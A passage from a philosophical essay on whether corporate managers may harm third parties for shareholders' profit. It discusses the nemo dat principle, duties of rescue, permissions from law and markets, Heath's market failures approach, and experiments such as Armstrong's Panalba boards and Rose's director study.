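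Many writers agree that firms should help in such cases, but think that managers who do so act against their duty to shareholders. Mejia thinks the manager helps *because* she is the shareholders' agent. Decent shareholders would want those people to live, but can't save them on their own. A shareholder in Chicago could give a pint of blood, but it would not reach the injured in time. *Principal-agent problems*, a textbook chapter that follows Mejia here, describes this in terms of the principals' "moral interests", their interests in having their agents fulfil some of their moral responsibilities.

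The nemo dat principle leads to the same answer more directly. A man who owned the barges himself would surely wrong the people on the roofs if he left them stranded to save $20,000. If so, he has no moral permission to leave them, and he cannot give his manager a permission he lacks. Leaving the barges moored is then like leaving out the filter, because it wrongs somebody and loyalty cannot make it permissible. Declining to build the wall is different, because someone who gives his money to a hospital does not wrong every town that could have used it.

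### How clear the line is

Mejia's distinction puts the barges and the wall on opposite sides, but he changed it between his two articles. In 2019 he asked mainly whether a duty leaves latitude of any sort. In 2020 he separated discretion, the freedom to decide *whether* to help on a particular occasion, from latitude, which he now confined to *how*, when and whom to help. If a foreigner asks the way in a language that only you speak, you have discretion because you may sometimes hurry past, but no latitude because the only way to help him is to give directions.

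Mejia now thinks that managers take on some discretionary duties of this sort. A loyal employee might ask for an advance on his pay to help with his wedding, or a trusted supplier with a flooded warehouse might need a few extra days. The manager need not agree every time, but she would be callous if she never did. The shareholders could hardly deal with such requests themselves. They cannot rearrange the factory's production while the supplier cleans up, and it would be absurd for them to take up a collection for the wedding.

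So a duty can be discretionary and still pass to the manager, a possibility Mejia had left open in 2019. The test in the later article is whether the duty is narrow, meaning that it calls for a particular kind of help or concerns particular people, so that shareholders could not easily meet it individually. This seems a better test than the earlier one, but it gives the manager the new problem of deciding when to help on behalf of people who would decide differently. Mejia suggests that she ask shareholders to approve general policies, try to imagine what they would want, or favour good deeds that also suit the firm's financial goals. He sees difficulties with each, including the danger that she will imagine shareholders who are like herself.

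It is also unclear how much a rescue must cost before the manager may refuse. If the barges would probably sink, sending them might cost $2 million, or $2 a share. Few shareholders would notice that loss, but few would notice $8 a share for the wall either. If we measured the sacrifice by what each shareholder loses, a company with enough shareholders would have to pay for almost anything. If we measured it against the firm's profits instead, a struggling company would be allowed to leave people on roofs when a rich one would have to save them. That may be right, but Mejia does not say at what cost a sacrifice stops being minor, and probably nobody could.

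The requirement that nobody else can help largely separates rescue from charity. Only the factory has barges, whereas anyone with $8 million could pay for the wall. Mejia's discussion of the drug company Merck shows how hard this requirement can be to apply. Merck developed Mectizan, a treatment for river blindness, when 85 million people were at risk of the disease. In some small towns, almost everyone had the infection and all the adults over 45 were blind. Merck could not find governments or other organisations willing to buy and distribute the drug, so it gave it away, promising "as much as needed for as long as needed".

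Mejia argues that if a duty of rescue is strict only when nobody else can help, Merck was free to decide whether to make and donate the drug itself. Other companies could have made it if Merck had given up its patent or licensed them to use it. Merck's strict duty was to let them do so, which would have cost it little.

This seems too easy on Merck if no other company would have taken up the offer. Suppose a second factory also has barges near the flooded town, and its manager refuses to send them. The fact that somebody else could have gone does not permit the first manager to leave the people on the roofs. Mejia leaves open whether a duty is strict only for the sole possible rescuer, and notes that the philosopher Barbara Herman thinks a duty can be strict whenever it meets a fundamental need without significant sacrifice. On her view, Merck may have had to do more than share its patent.

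Other cases are harder to place. The Gabelli School of Business, where Mejia teaches, describes his example of a manufacturer that could turn two warehouses into temporary housing for hundreds of people displaced by a hurricane, with a small loss of profit. This is close to the earthquake case if they would otherwise sleep outdoors in winter, but closer to the case of the supplier who needs a few extra days if there are hotel rooms an hour away. In *The Peculiar Nature of the Duty to Help During a Pandemic*, Mejia (2021) added a fourth type of duty to the three in his 2020 article because he thought the duty to help in a global pandemic had its own logic.

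Other writers have so far used Mejia's distinction more than they have criticised it. Cambridge University Press' *Crossref Citations* lists works up to 2026 that cite his 2019 article, and none is titled as a reply to it. Mansell returned to the subject in 2025, using Thomas Hobbes's theory of corporations to defend the idea that shareholders authorise managers, but did not dispute which duties pass to them.

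Aaron Ancell, another philosopher on that list, comes closest to testing this distinction. In a 2023 article, he argues that duties of rescue can plausibly require corporations to speak out against hate speech and misinformation. In a later article, he denies that companies wrong their shareholders by taking stands on contentious issues such as abortion, whereas Mejia would leave such questions to the shareholders.

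Some speech is clearly a form of rescue. If a false rumour is sending drivers towards a collapsed bridge, and a company owns the only radio station they can hear, its manager must broadcast a correction, even if her shareholders oppose corporate activism. The manager of a shampoo company who wants to take a public position on abortion is in a different situation, because many other people can make the same argument, including any shareholder who agrees with it.

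## Permissions that come from the law or the market

The most direct objection to the nemo dat principle is that agents can have permissions that their principals lack. For example, a father may not remove his daughter's inflamed appendix himself, but he may ask a surgeon to do it, and the surgeon may operate. If agents can have such permissions, perhaps a manager may leave out the filter even though the shareholders may not.

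### The surgeon and the tattooist

The father does give the surgeon consent on his daughter's behalf. An English criminal case, the Court of Appeal's *BM, R v* (2018), shows how little an agent may do with consent alone. According to a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018), the defendant was a registered tattooist and body piercer with no medical training who had started to offer "body modifications". He cut off an ear and a nipple, and split a tongue to look like a reptile's, all without anaesthetic.

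Prosecutors charged him with wounding three customers with intent to do grievous bodily harm. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider the customers' consent as a defence, and the Court of Appeal agreed. In a passage quoted on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, the court said that elective surgery is reasonable only if "carried out by someone qualified to perform it", and referred to the "professional and regulatory superstructure" that governs doctors.

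People who visit a cosmetic surgeon give him much the same consent as these customers gave the tattooist. But the surgeon also has training and a licence that a regulator can take away. He did not get these from his patients, and the tattooist could not have got them from his customers.

Some people will think the tattooist did nothing morally wrong, regardless of the law, because adults may do as they like with their own ears. If they are right, the customers had a moral permission to part with their ears and could pass it on, so the tattooist had no permission that the customers lacked.

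Public authority works like the surgeon's licence. A landlord who has won a court order against a tenant may not break down the door himself, but a bailiff may. Although the landlord asks the bailiff to come, the bailiff's authority comes from the court. If the landlord sent his cousin, the cousin would have no more right to break in than the landlord.

These cases are therefore consistent with the nemo dat principle, which is only about what principals can *give*. A manager may get permission from another source, but her skill will seldom provide it, since skill does not make the dust harmless. Similarly, a surgeon's skill does not permit him to take a kidney from the man in the next bed, however badly his own patient needs one. The law or the market is a more plausible source of permission to harm third parties.

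### When the law allows the harm

Suppose the state gives the factory a permit to emit dust. The permit does not come from the shareholders, so the nemo dat principle does not stop the manager from relying on it. This leaves open whether the permit makes emitting the dust morally permissible.

The law sometimes seems to create a permission. Nearly everyone puts something into the air, by driving, cooking or heating a house, and we cannot determine by moral reflection exactly how much is too much, so a community needs a common limit. Suppose an environmental agency studies factory dust, listens to the neighbours as well as the firm, finds that ten tonnes a year does little more than dirty people's windows, and sets the limit there. A factory that emits nine tonnes then arguably wrongs nobody, even if some neighbours would have preferred a limit of five.

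But the permit would also have covered the dust if the shareholders had run the factory themselves. A pollution permit usually belongs to the factory, whoever is in charge, unlike a surgeon's licence, which belongs to the surgeon. The manager may emit nine tonnes because an owner could, not because she has a duty to investors.

How much a permit justifies also depends on what the agency knew. Suppose the firm's chemist finds that the dust contains lead, which the agency never tested for. The manager knows that a decision about dirty windows cannot justify poisoning children, even if the permit has ten years left. In the original filter case, a competent agency that knew the filter would cost $8 million and prevent $20 million of harm would probably have required it, so a manager whose permit doesn't require the filter should wonder what the agency missed.

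An agency might also know all the facts and still serve the firm. This can happen through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who regulate it. If the factory's lobbyists wrote the dust rule, and the official who signed it hoped for a job with the firm, then the shareholders have in effect written their own permission. They could not release themselves from what they owe the neighbours, and it is hard to see why getting the permission through a government agency would change that.

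In *Shareholder Primacy and the Moral Obligation of Directors*, Loewenstein and Geyer expect most people to agree that regulatory capture is wrong or at least morally questionable. They also discuss a case where the law had failed in several ways at once. The drug company Mylan raised the price of the EpiPen by 450 percent. The device injects epinephrine, which reverses life-threatening allergic reactions, so customers could hardly do without it.

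The price increase was legal, and the law had helped to make it profitable. The patent on epinephrine had expired, but a competitor needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which received nearly 1,600 applications for new generic drugs in the 2014 fiscal year and had approved none of them by the end of that year. Federal law at the time barred Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, from negotiating drug prices, and restricted re-importing drugs that American companies sold more cheaply abroad. Loewenstein and Geyer conclude that regulation, which is supposed to correct market failures, had caused this one.

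They recommend changing the law when it allows something that the public would condemn or that is wrong under a wide range of moral theories. This is sensible advice for a legislature, but Mylan's managers had to set a price before any legislature acted. The law did not forbid the increase, but nobody had decided that people with severe allergies ought to pay 450 percent more. The rules on approvals and imports had other purposes, and the high price was a side effect. If the increase wronged the customers, the managers could not defend it by citing rules that had merely left those customers without an alternative.

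Loewenstein and Geyer recommend that a director who objects to a profitable and lawful decision resign, and they compare her to a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer negotiating a settlement realises that the other side's lawyer has misunderstood the law. Correcting him would cost her client money. They think she must keep quiet unless her client agrees to the correction, and should withdraw from the case if she cannot bear to keep quiet.

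The lawyer's permission to keep quiet does not come from his job, because the client could have kept quiet too if he had been negotiating for himself. The other side also has its own lawyer, whose job is to know the law, while the factory's neighbours have nobody in the manager's office. In any case, Loewenstein and Geyer are mainly asking what courts can enforce. They doubt that a law telling directors to "act morally" would be any use, because a utilitarian director might conclude that she should maximise profit or that she should dissolve the company. They reject shareholder primacy as an *ethical* theory, and agree that no serious moral theory would tell directors to maximise profit no matter what. Their advice to resign therefore does not imply that a manager who stays may leave out the filter.

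If no law covers the dust, nobody has authorised it. Texaco's managers in Ecuador could say that they had broken no law, but this did not mean that anyone with authority had considered the villagers' water and decided that the villagers must put up with losing it. Von Kriegstein points out that law is a blunt instrument and that regulators are often slow to react to new developments. Even a legislature that deliberately leaves something unregulated may not approve of it. Breaking a promise to visit a dying friend is wrong, but it is legal because we would not want the police to enforce such promises.

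A manager has a better case for doing something harmful if the law *orders* her to do it. Suppose safety rules require her to blow dust out of the workshop to protect her workers, but forbid the only filter that would fit, because of the fire risk. Von Kriegstein thinks we have good reasons to obey even bad laws, as long as they are legitimate and not egregiously unjust. But most of the laws that managers cite to defend themselves only permit harm. For example, a manager with a permit to emit dust can still legally install a filter.

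### Why a firm may ruin its rivals

Competition is a more promising source of permission, because it lets firms do serious harm without anyone's consent. Mejia observes that managers may put competitors out of business by developing better products at lower prices. The owner of the ruined business might lose as much as a farmer whose crops the dust has spoiled, which raises the question of why only the farmer has a complaint.

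Joseph Heath has an answer, which he calls the market failures approach. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We let firms compete for profit because competitive markets are more efficient than any other arrangement we know of.
2. Markets are fully efficient only under certain conditions. For example, buyers must know what they are buying, no firm may have the power to set prices, and producers must bear the costs of what they produce.
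3. When a firm makes money because one of these conditions fails, its pursuit of profit no longer serves the purpose that justified it.
4. Laws correct some of these failures, but they cannot correct them all.
5. Firms should therefore refrain from exploiting the failures that remain, even when the law would let them.

An outcome is "efficient" here, or Pareto efficient, if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that markets always reach such an outcome under a set of idealised conditions. Real markets never fully meet those conditions, but Heath thinks they come close often enough to be worth having.

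The argument also explains why firms may aim at profit rather than efficiency. Von Kriegstein compares a market to a soccer tournament whose organiser wants to entertain the crowd. The players should try to win, because a match in which both sides tried to entertain would probably be dull. Similarly, firms in a market find the cheapest way to make something only if they are trying to beat each other.

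Suppose a rival makes roof tiles for $9 each and sells them for $10. Our firm builds a better kiln, which lets it make the same tiles for $6 and sell them for $8. Now suppose instead that it gets its costs down to $6 by leaving out a filter, so that each tile does $5 of harm to the neighbours. Here is what each party gains or loses, in dollars, when a customer buys one of our tiles instead of the rival's:

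| | Better kiln | No filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customer | +2 | +2 |
| Our firm | +2 | +2 |
| Rival | −1 | −1 |
| Neighbours | 0 | −5 |
| Total | +3 | −2 |

The customer, our firm and the rival each gain or lose the same amount of money in both cases. But the better kiln saves $3 worth of labour and fuel on every tile, while leaving out the filter only shifts a cost onto people outside the sale and makes it larger. Economists call such a cost a negative externality.

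Heath's justification applies to the practice of competing, not to each sale separately, so the table does not show that a firm may harm anyone as long as the total is positive. A manager who reasoned that way would be back to adding up everyone's dollars. The rival loses $1 on this tile, but he buys his bread, shoes and kiln from firms that have to compete for his business, and he would probably be poorer if nobody were allowed to undersell anybody.

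A simpler explanation is that the rival has no complaint because his customers never belonged to him. They may buy their tiles wherever they like, whereas the neighbours' lungs are their own. This seems right, and it gives the same answer about the kiln and the filter, but it explains less about a firm that overcharges because it has no competitors. Nobody owns a right to cheap tiles, yet the overcharging is still wrong on Heath's approach, because exploiting power over prices makes markets work worse.

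Heath's approach would therefore count against the EpiPen price increase if Mylan could charge so much only because rivals could not enter the market. Some monopolies are acceptable on his view. Wayne Norman, who defends a version of the approach, notes that we deliberately give inventors a temporary monopoly so that they can recover the cost of inventing. This defense would be hard to apply to the increase if the drug's patent had already expired.

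Heath first summed up his view as "the ethical firm does not seek to profit from market failure", but later recognised that this was somewhat misleading. For instance, a newcomer to an industry with inflated prices profits from the lack of competition but also helps to end it. His more detailed rules require firms to compete only through price and quality, to tell customers what they need to know, and not to put up barriers to new competitors or lobby against regulations that correct market failures. The rule against lobbying would forbid the factory to capture its regulator.

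### Is efficiency enough?

According to *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Heath does not base these rules on rights or fairness. This is an advantage if we want rules that people with different moral views can accept. But it gives an odd explanation of what is wrong with the dust, because it appeals to the allocation of resources, while the neighbours would say that the firm is making them ill.

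Another problem, Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, is that Heath's approach fails to rule out significant harms even when competition is perfect. A man might be so poor that he agrees to clean out a furnace for $5 a day, knowing the fumes will probably kill him within ten years. Nobody has deceived him, no outsider breathes the fumes, and many firms are competing for workers. If the firm bought him a mask, he would be better off and its owners slightly worse off, so the outcome without the mask may well be Pareto efficient. But many people would think the owners wrong him by not buying it.

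Endörfer and Larue also think that Heath faces a dilemma in real markets. His approach demands too much of firms if they must do whatever efficiency requires, and too little if they need not aim for efficiency. The difficulty arises partly because fixing one market failure can make another worse. Suppose a factory with no dust filter is the only maker of tiles for miles around. It keeps its prices high by making fewer tiles, so it also makes less dust. If its manager stopped exploiting her power over prices but did nothing else, she would sell more tiles and the neighbours would breathe more dust. She would need to know a good deal of economics to work out which failure to correct first, and by how much.

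*The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019) accepts that the economic case for markets is an ethical one, because it is good for consumers to get what they want. But it disputes Heath's account of the ethics that follows from that case. A person can believe that markets are justified and that competing in them is permissible without believing that efficiency is the only limit on how to compete.

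These criticisms suggest that Heath has found a necessary but not sufficient condition for a market permission. If a firm's profit comes from a market failure, the benefits of competition cannot justify the harm it does. But even if the profit has another source, the harm may still be wrong for some other reason, as it seems to be with the man in the furnace.

### Whose limits are they?

Heath thinks of these limits as part of a professional code for managers, like the codes for doctors and lawyers. Von Kriegstein agrees with most of the limits but thinks they bind shareholders first, and that managers inherit them.

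He begins by asking why managers would have such a code. On Heath's account, we need professions when we cannot judge whether someone has served us well. If your brakes fail a week after a mechanic repaired them, you can be fairly sure he did a bad job, but if you lose a court case, you may never know whether your lawyer was to blame. A professional code helps clients trust people whose work they cannot check. Shareholders cannot check most of what managers do, so this explains why managers should be loyal to them, but not why managers owe anything to the public, who are not their clients.

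Others have tried to fill this gap by saying that managers are committed to public welfare or market efficiency. Von Kriegstein replies that this confuses the aim of the players with the aim of the tournament. A manager's job is to help her own firm succeed, and most managers would not say they were working for the efficiency of the economy.

Shareholders invest to make money for themselves. Von Kriegstein argues that people who take part in a justified institution ought to act in ways that fit its justification. If we allow shareholders to pursue their own interests because competition benefits everyone, they should not do so in ways that defeat that purpose. They therefore have a duty not to exploit market failures, and by the nemo dat principle they cannot hire a manager to exploit those failures for them.

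He adds that it would be strange if the limits bound only managers, because shareholders would then be free to exploit a market failure themselves but not to employ anyone else to do it. A few permissions do work that way. For example, a man may tell his wife that he no longer loves her, but he should not send his secretary to do it. Exploiting a monopoly does not seem to be personal in that way.

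An ordinary shareholder may object that she has never heard of a negative externality. Von Kriegstein replies that she need not understand her duties in detail, just as she need not understand how the firm makes its money. A dentist who owns shares in the tile company relies on its managers to earn her a return and to do nothing in her name that she ought not to do. If the shareholders do not care what the company does in their name, he thinks the manager has a reason to resign, but not to act wrongly on their behalf.

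It matters whether the limits reach managers directly or through shareholders, even though managers have to respect them either way. Von Kriegstein points out that under Heath's version, a manager can say that her duty to the market conflicted with her duty to her employer, and that she chose loyalty. If the limits bind shareholders first, she loses that defence.

Von Kriegstein's argument is about limits, but managers seem to get their permission to compete in the same way. The owner of a tile company may ruin a rival by building a better kiln, so her manager may do it for her. Because the shareholders have this permission themselves, competition does not even appear to be an exception to the nemo dat principle, unlike the surgeon's case.

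### When everyone else does it

If none of the other tile makers has a filter, a manager who fits one will have higher costs than her rivals. If the difference is large enough, she will lose her customers to firms that go on polluting. Loewenstein and Geyer think this is a serious weakness in Heath's approach. They say the approach gives managers a rationale for restraint but offers no convincing reason to expect restraint from them, and that changing the law would work better.

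They are probably right about the law, since a rule requiring every firm to fit a filter would protect the neighbours without leaving a firm that fits one at a disadvantage. But managers may have a duty even if we cannot rely on them to fulfil it. Von Kriegstein answers that "everyone else does it" can be an excuse but never a permission, and that it is a good excuse only when the pressure seriously threatens the firm's survival. If a filter adds $1 to the cost of a tile on which the firm makes $2, the manager will earn less for her shareholders, but the firm can afford it. If the firm makes only 50 cents on each tile and cannot raise its price, she may have to choose between fitting the filter and closing down. Von Kriegstein doubts that competition is this fierce in most industries.

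Even then, her excuse has conditions. Following the economist William Baumol, von Kriegstein says that a firm in this position should try to change the situation by agreeing standards with its main competitors or, if that fails, by telling the government that the industry's incentives are bad. At the very least, it should not lobby against effective regulation. A manager who says she would fit a filter if her rivals had to has no excuse if she also pays lobbyists to block that requirement.

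A manager who claims that the law permits her dust must show that a legitimate authority considered this kind of harm and decided, with proper regard for the people who would suffer it, that they should bear it. It is not enough that no statute forbids the dust. She must also have told the authority what she knew, and not have bought its decision. If she appeals to the market instead, she must show that the harm comes from offering customers a better or cheaper product, that the product is not cheaper merely because she has shifted part of the burden of making it onto others, and that the people she harms have no other claim against her. The manager with the better kiln can show this to the rival she has ruined. The manager without a filter might be able to offer the rival some justification, but she would still have to justify the dust to the neighbours.

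## Experiments on people who decide on behalf of shareholders

A manager who leaves out the filter would need a strong argument that doing so is permissible. She may never look for one if working for investors makes the harm seem like part of her job. An experiment could test whether people think this way by giving them a profitable but harmful choice and asking some to decide for themselves and others to decide for shareholders. Jacob Rose ran a similar experiment with company directors, but the best-known experiment is older and makes a different comparison.

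### The Panalba boards

Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, asked people to play the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, at an emergency meeting in 1969. Upjohn's antibiotic Panalba brought in 12 percent of the company's American income. Scientists estimated that each year the drug killed 14 to 22 people who would have lived if they had taken a competitor's product, which worked as well and cost about the same. The Food and Drug Administration intended to ban Panalba. Each board had 45 minutes to choose among five options, from recalling the drug at once to selling it as hard as possible while using the courts and political influence to stop the ban.

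The case was real, and Upjohn had fought the ban, but Armstrong made up the financial estimates to make the choice stark. By his estimates, fighting the ban instead of recalling the drug saved shareholders $16 million and cost customers $33.8 million in uncompensated deaths and illnesses.

Nearly 2,000 people in ten countries took part, in 319 groups. Most were management students, though 55 groups came from executive training courses. Some boards received no instructions about whom to serve. Others learned that the board had long ago resolved to maximise profit for shareholders, or that it had resolved to consider every group that contributed to the firm. In a fourth version, representatives of employees, customers, suppliers and the local community sat on the board.

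| Board's instructions or membership | Groups | Fought the ban | Took a middle course | Recalled the drug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No instructions | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Serve shareholders | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Consider all groups | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Representatives on the board | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

Armstrong also described the case in a questionnaire to 71 teachers, managers and students. Of these, 97 percent called Upjohn's decision irresponsible, and 2 percent said they would have made the same decision if they had been chairman. Sitting on a board may not by itself explain why people accepted a decision they would otherwise have refused, because the board exercise differed from the questionnaire in other ways. Questionnaire respondents were judging what a company had already done, without colleagues to persuade them. On the boards without representatives, three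 of the seven members had role sheets that inclined them towards the drug, and the president's sheet mentioned a friendly judge who might block the ban.

The comparison between the second and third rows is better, because the same seven characters sat on both kinds of board. But Armstrong changed both the boards' role and the information they received. Boards serving shareholders saw only the shareholders' losses under each option, while boards considering everyone also saw the losses to customers and employees. He tested the fuller accounts separately on 24 boards with no instructions about their role, and these boards did no better than 30 boards that saw only the shareholders' losses. He reports that the new role alone did not work either, and that only the two changes together produced a significant improvement.

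Boards with no instructions behaved almost exactly like boards told to maximise profit. Armstrong inferred that managers tend to act as servants of the shareholders without being asked. Yet of the 268 participants he questioned before the meeting, 76 percent said that as managers they would consider all the groups, and only 21 percent said they would put shareholders first. Afterwards they rated their conduct as closer to the shareholder role than they had predicted. Perhaps the meeting brought out a sense of duty to shareholders that they had not noticed before, or perhaps they went along with colleagues who liked the drug.

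Nobody in the experiment played a sole owner selling his own antibiotic, so we cannot tell whether participants would have refused to do for themselves what they did for shareholders. The closest evidence Armstrong cites comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Many gave severe shocks on command, but few did so when they could choose the level. However, an experimenter giving orders in the same room puts much more pressure on his agent than 100,000 shareholders put on theirs.

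Armstrong's two instructions roughly match strategic and multi-fiduciary synthesis. He did not tell any board to serve the shareholders without wronging the customers, which is what Goodpaster would have advised. Testing that instruction would have been useful, because only 24 of the 116 boards told to consider everyone recalled the drug. Their own accounts put the total loss at $22 million for a recall and $38 million for fighting the ban.

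### Directors and partners

*Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (Rose, 2007) reports an experiment on 34 serving directors of large American companies, recruited at a national training seminar. On average they were 57 years old and had sat on six boards, and nearly all were men. Rose randomly assigned half of them to decide as directors of a listed company and half as partners in a private firm. Both groups read the same two cases.

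In the first case, the firm owned one of the last stands of old-growth forest in Oregon, and a temporary gap in federal rules allowed it to fell the trees at a profit. In the second case, the firm's plastics factory released two toxins. The government had just limited one. The other, Toxin B, was equally dangerous according to recent university research, but no agency regulated it, and the firm's lawyers thought none might ever do so. Controlling Toxin B would reduce earnings every year, even after allowing for effects on the firm's reputation.

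| Vote | As directors | As partners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the forest | 1 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Control Toxin B | 2 of 17 | 14 of 17 |

Toxin B closely resembles the factory dust, because the harm is serious, lawful and profitable. Most people deciding as owners would not inflict it on the public for their own gain, but nearly all those deciding for shareholders would. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments. The evidence on the forest is weaker. Rose reports a probability below 1 in 1,000 there too, but his counts give about 4 in 100 on Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The forest is also a less useful case for the nemo dat principle, because people disagree about whether an owner who fells his own trees wrongs anyone.

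The partners may have overstated their own willingness to control Toxin B. When Rose asked how most other partners would vote, only 8 of the 17 expected them to control it, and people sometimes reveal their own inclinations when they predict what others will do. But only 1 of the 17 directors expected other directors to control it, so a gap between the two groups remains even in these predictions.

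Unlike directors, partners spend their own money and may have to pay the firm's debts if someone sues. Rose did not think fear of such losses explained the result. Partners who believed more strongly that firms should protect society were more likely to vote for controlling the toxin, but these beliefs made no difference among directors. With 17 people in each group, this is only suggestive.

In interviews afterwards, all the participants recognised the ethical problem. Nearly all the directors said that their main responsibility was to shareholders, and most gave the law as their reason. One said that he could not let personal feelings lead him to "violate [his] responsibility to owners". He seems to have regarded concern for the public's health as a personal feeling rather than a duty that he and the owners both owed to other people.

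These directors may only have been offering an excuse, such as "I had to", rather than claiming that they were morally permitted to decide as they did. Many found the decision upsetting and feared that shareholders would sue them if they sacrificed profit. Rose did not ask his participants which they meant, and some might not have known.

The one director who voted against profit in both cases served as a "social responsibility officer" on two boards. Even he seems to have felt that he needed a financial reason. He told Rose that the accountants' estimates were probably wrong and had left out the long-term costs of harming society. He did not argue that shareholders had no right to poison people.

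Other research suggests that Rose's directors were not unusual in how they saw their duty. *Shareholderism*, a paper on board members' values, cites a large 1989 survey in which Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver found that directors may feel trapped by their traditional legal responsibility to shareholders. *Company growth and Board attitudes to corporate social responsibility* (2008) likewise reports that the boards it covers took a narrow view of their fiduciary duty. These findings don't come from experiments, so they show what directors believe but not how much those beliefs change their decisions.

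### Hiring someone to be selfish

If agents feel free to do things for their principals that they would not do for themselves, principals may notice and take advantage. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases got close to nothing. One explanation is that principals feel less responsible because they did not choose the amount, while agents feel they are only carrying out orders.

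*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher 2012) studied who gets blamed when one person can hand a decision to another. Students in Zurich were put into groups of four, and each group got 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each. Player A could give everyone five points, or keep nine, give nine to player B and leave one each for the other two players, the recipients. In some versions, A could also hand the decision to B, who then had to make it. One recipient, chosen at random, could give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

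When A chose the unfair split himself, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from him. When he delegated the decision and B chose the unfair split, they took 3.96 from B and only 1.31 from A. Delegating was A's most profitable option on average, and many players seem to have realised this. Only 17 percent of A players delegated when recipients could not punish anyone, compared with 56 percent when they could. In another version, 96 students played ten rounds with changing partners. Recipients punished A and B in the same pattern throughout, and delegation became more common with practice.

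Delegation did not make the results less fair when recipients could punish. About 39 percent of groups ended up with the unfair split when A could delegate, and 38 percent when A could not. One likely reason this differs from Hamman and colleagues' results is that the principals in their experiment hired agents repeatedly and could look for one who would share very little, whereas Bartling and Fischbacher's players had to take whichever B they got.

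In both sets of experiments, the selfish player kept money that the experimenters had supplied. Declining to share a windfall is in some ways more like refusing to build the flood wall than like leaving out the filter and poisoning people, although recipients who paid to punish the unfair split obviously thought it was wrong. The players were also not fiduciaries. B owed A no loyalty, received no instructions and earned as much from the unfair split as A did.

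Recipients punished B almost as heavily as they punished an A who made the unfair choice himself, so they did not think delegation excused B much. This fits the nemo dat principle. But they punished A only lightly when he delegated the choice, which the principle gives them no reason to do.

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a formula that predicts this pattern better than formulas based only on how unequal the result was or how unkind a player had meant to be. Let *p* be the probability of the unfair split before anyone acts, and *q* its probability once A has delegated. If *q* is larger than *p* and B then chooses the unfair split, their shares of responsibility are:

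- A's share = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)
- B's share = (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)

If A and B are about equally likely to be unfair, *q* is close to *p* and nearly all the responsibility falls on B. This predicts well whom people will punish, but it is a poor account of who did wrong. Under the formula, a landlord could escape responsibility for freezing his tenants by hiring an agent no more ruthless than himself. If he hired an agent who was *certain* to turn off the heating, *q* would be 1 and the agent's share would be zero, even though the agent turned it off freely. The formula divides a fixed amount of responsibility between the two, but both can be fully responsible for the same act.

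Follow-up experiments are further reason not to treat blame as a measure of wrongdoing. Oexl and Grossman (2013) let the intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. Recipients still punished him more than when the first player chose one of those outcomes directly, even though he had no fair option. The first player again escaped some punishment and earned more by delegating the choice. But shifting blame does not always work. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce the decision. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both of them more for unfair decisions that the spokesperson announced, apparently because of how spokespersons delivered the news.

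### What people do and what they may do

Fifteen of Rose's 17 directors thought that a director should leave Toxin B alone, but they were mostly reporting what they believed the law required. Their votes are therefore weak evidence about morality, even though we often trust experienced people about the ethics of their own work. None of the explanations Rose records gives a reason why poisoning the public becomes acceptable when somebody else receives the profit.

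Citing the votes as proof of the nemo dat principle would be equally wrong. The principle would be just as likely to be true whether all 17 directors or none had voted to control the toxin. The votes suggest that people often act as if the principle were false. To call this a mistake, we need the argument that shareholders have no permission to poison people and so cannot give that permission to directors. We also cannot find out what owners are permitted to do by asking what they would do. Three of the 17 partners would have left Toxin B uncontrolled for their own profit, but this does not give directors permission to do it for shareholders.

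Armstrong and Green (2012), in *Effects of corporate social responsibility and irresponsibility policies*, come close to confusing the two questions. They count an action as irresponsible if it is harmful and managers "would be unwilling to undertake" it when acting for themselves. A decent manager can usefully ask herself whether she would be unwilling, because she may find that she is treating her job as permission to do things she would otherwise refuse to do. But a callous manager would pass the test easily, because he would be willing to do the same harm when acting for himself. Armstrong and Green avoid this problem by also asking whether a reasonable person would expect the action to do substantial net harm.

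From their review of the experiments, they conclude that a code of ethics reduces the risk of irresponsible decisions if it requires the firm to treat stakeholders fairly while pursuing long-term profit. They add that senior managers must support the code and that the accounts should cover the effects on stakeholders. Such a code is closer to Goodpaster's view than either instruction Armstrong gave his boards in the 1970s, because it keeps profit as the aim and limits how managers may pursue it.

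Rose was more pessimistic about teaching ethics. He thought it would do little for directors who already saw the ethical problem but believed the law left them no choice, and that only a change in the law would help. He may be right about directors who understand the law, but a director who misunderstands it could vote differently once corrected.

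## What corporate law requires of directors, including those of AI companies

Most of Rose's directors said they left Toxin B uncontrolled because of the law. If they were right, a shareholder could get a court to force a board to take the more profitable course. American courts have done something like this only in a few unusual situations, which don't normally include a decision to spend money on protecting the public.

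Most of the important rulings on directors' duties come from Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, often without doing much business there. The law of the state of incorporation governs the relationship between a company's directors and its shareholders. Other laws cover pollution, wages and unsafe products, and they bind the company wherever it operates.

### What judges leave to directors

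Suppose a board votes to fit the $8 million filter, and a shareholder sues because leaving it out would have cost only $3 million. Under the business judgment rule, as Loewenstein and Geyer explain, courts do not review a business decision unless the shareholder proves that the directors had a conflict of interest or utterly failed to inform themselves. A court may also step in if the decision had no rational basis, but the board can say that cleaner air will help the company recruit workers or stay on good terms with regulators, and it need not show that these benefits are worth the extra $5 million.

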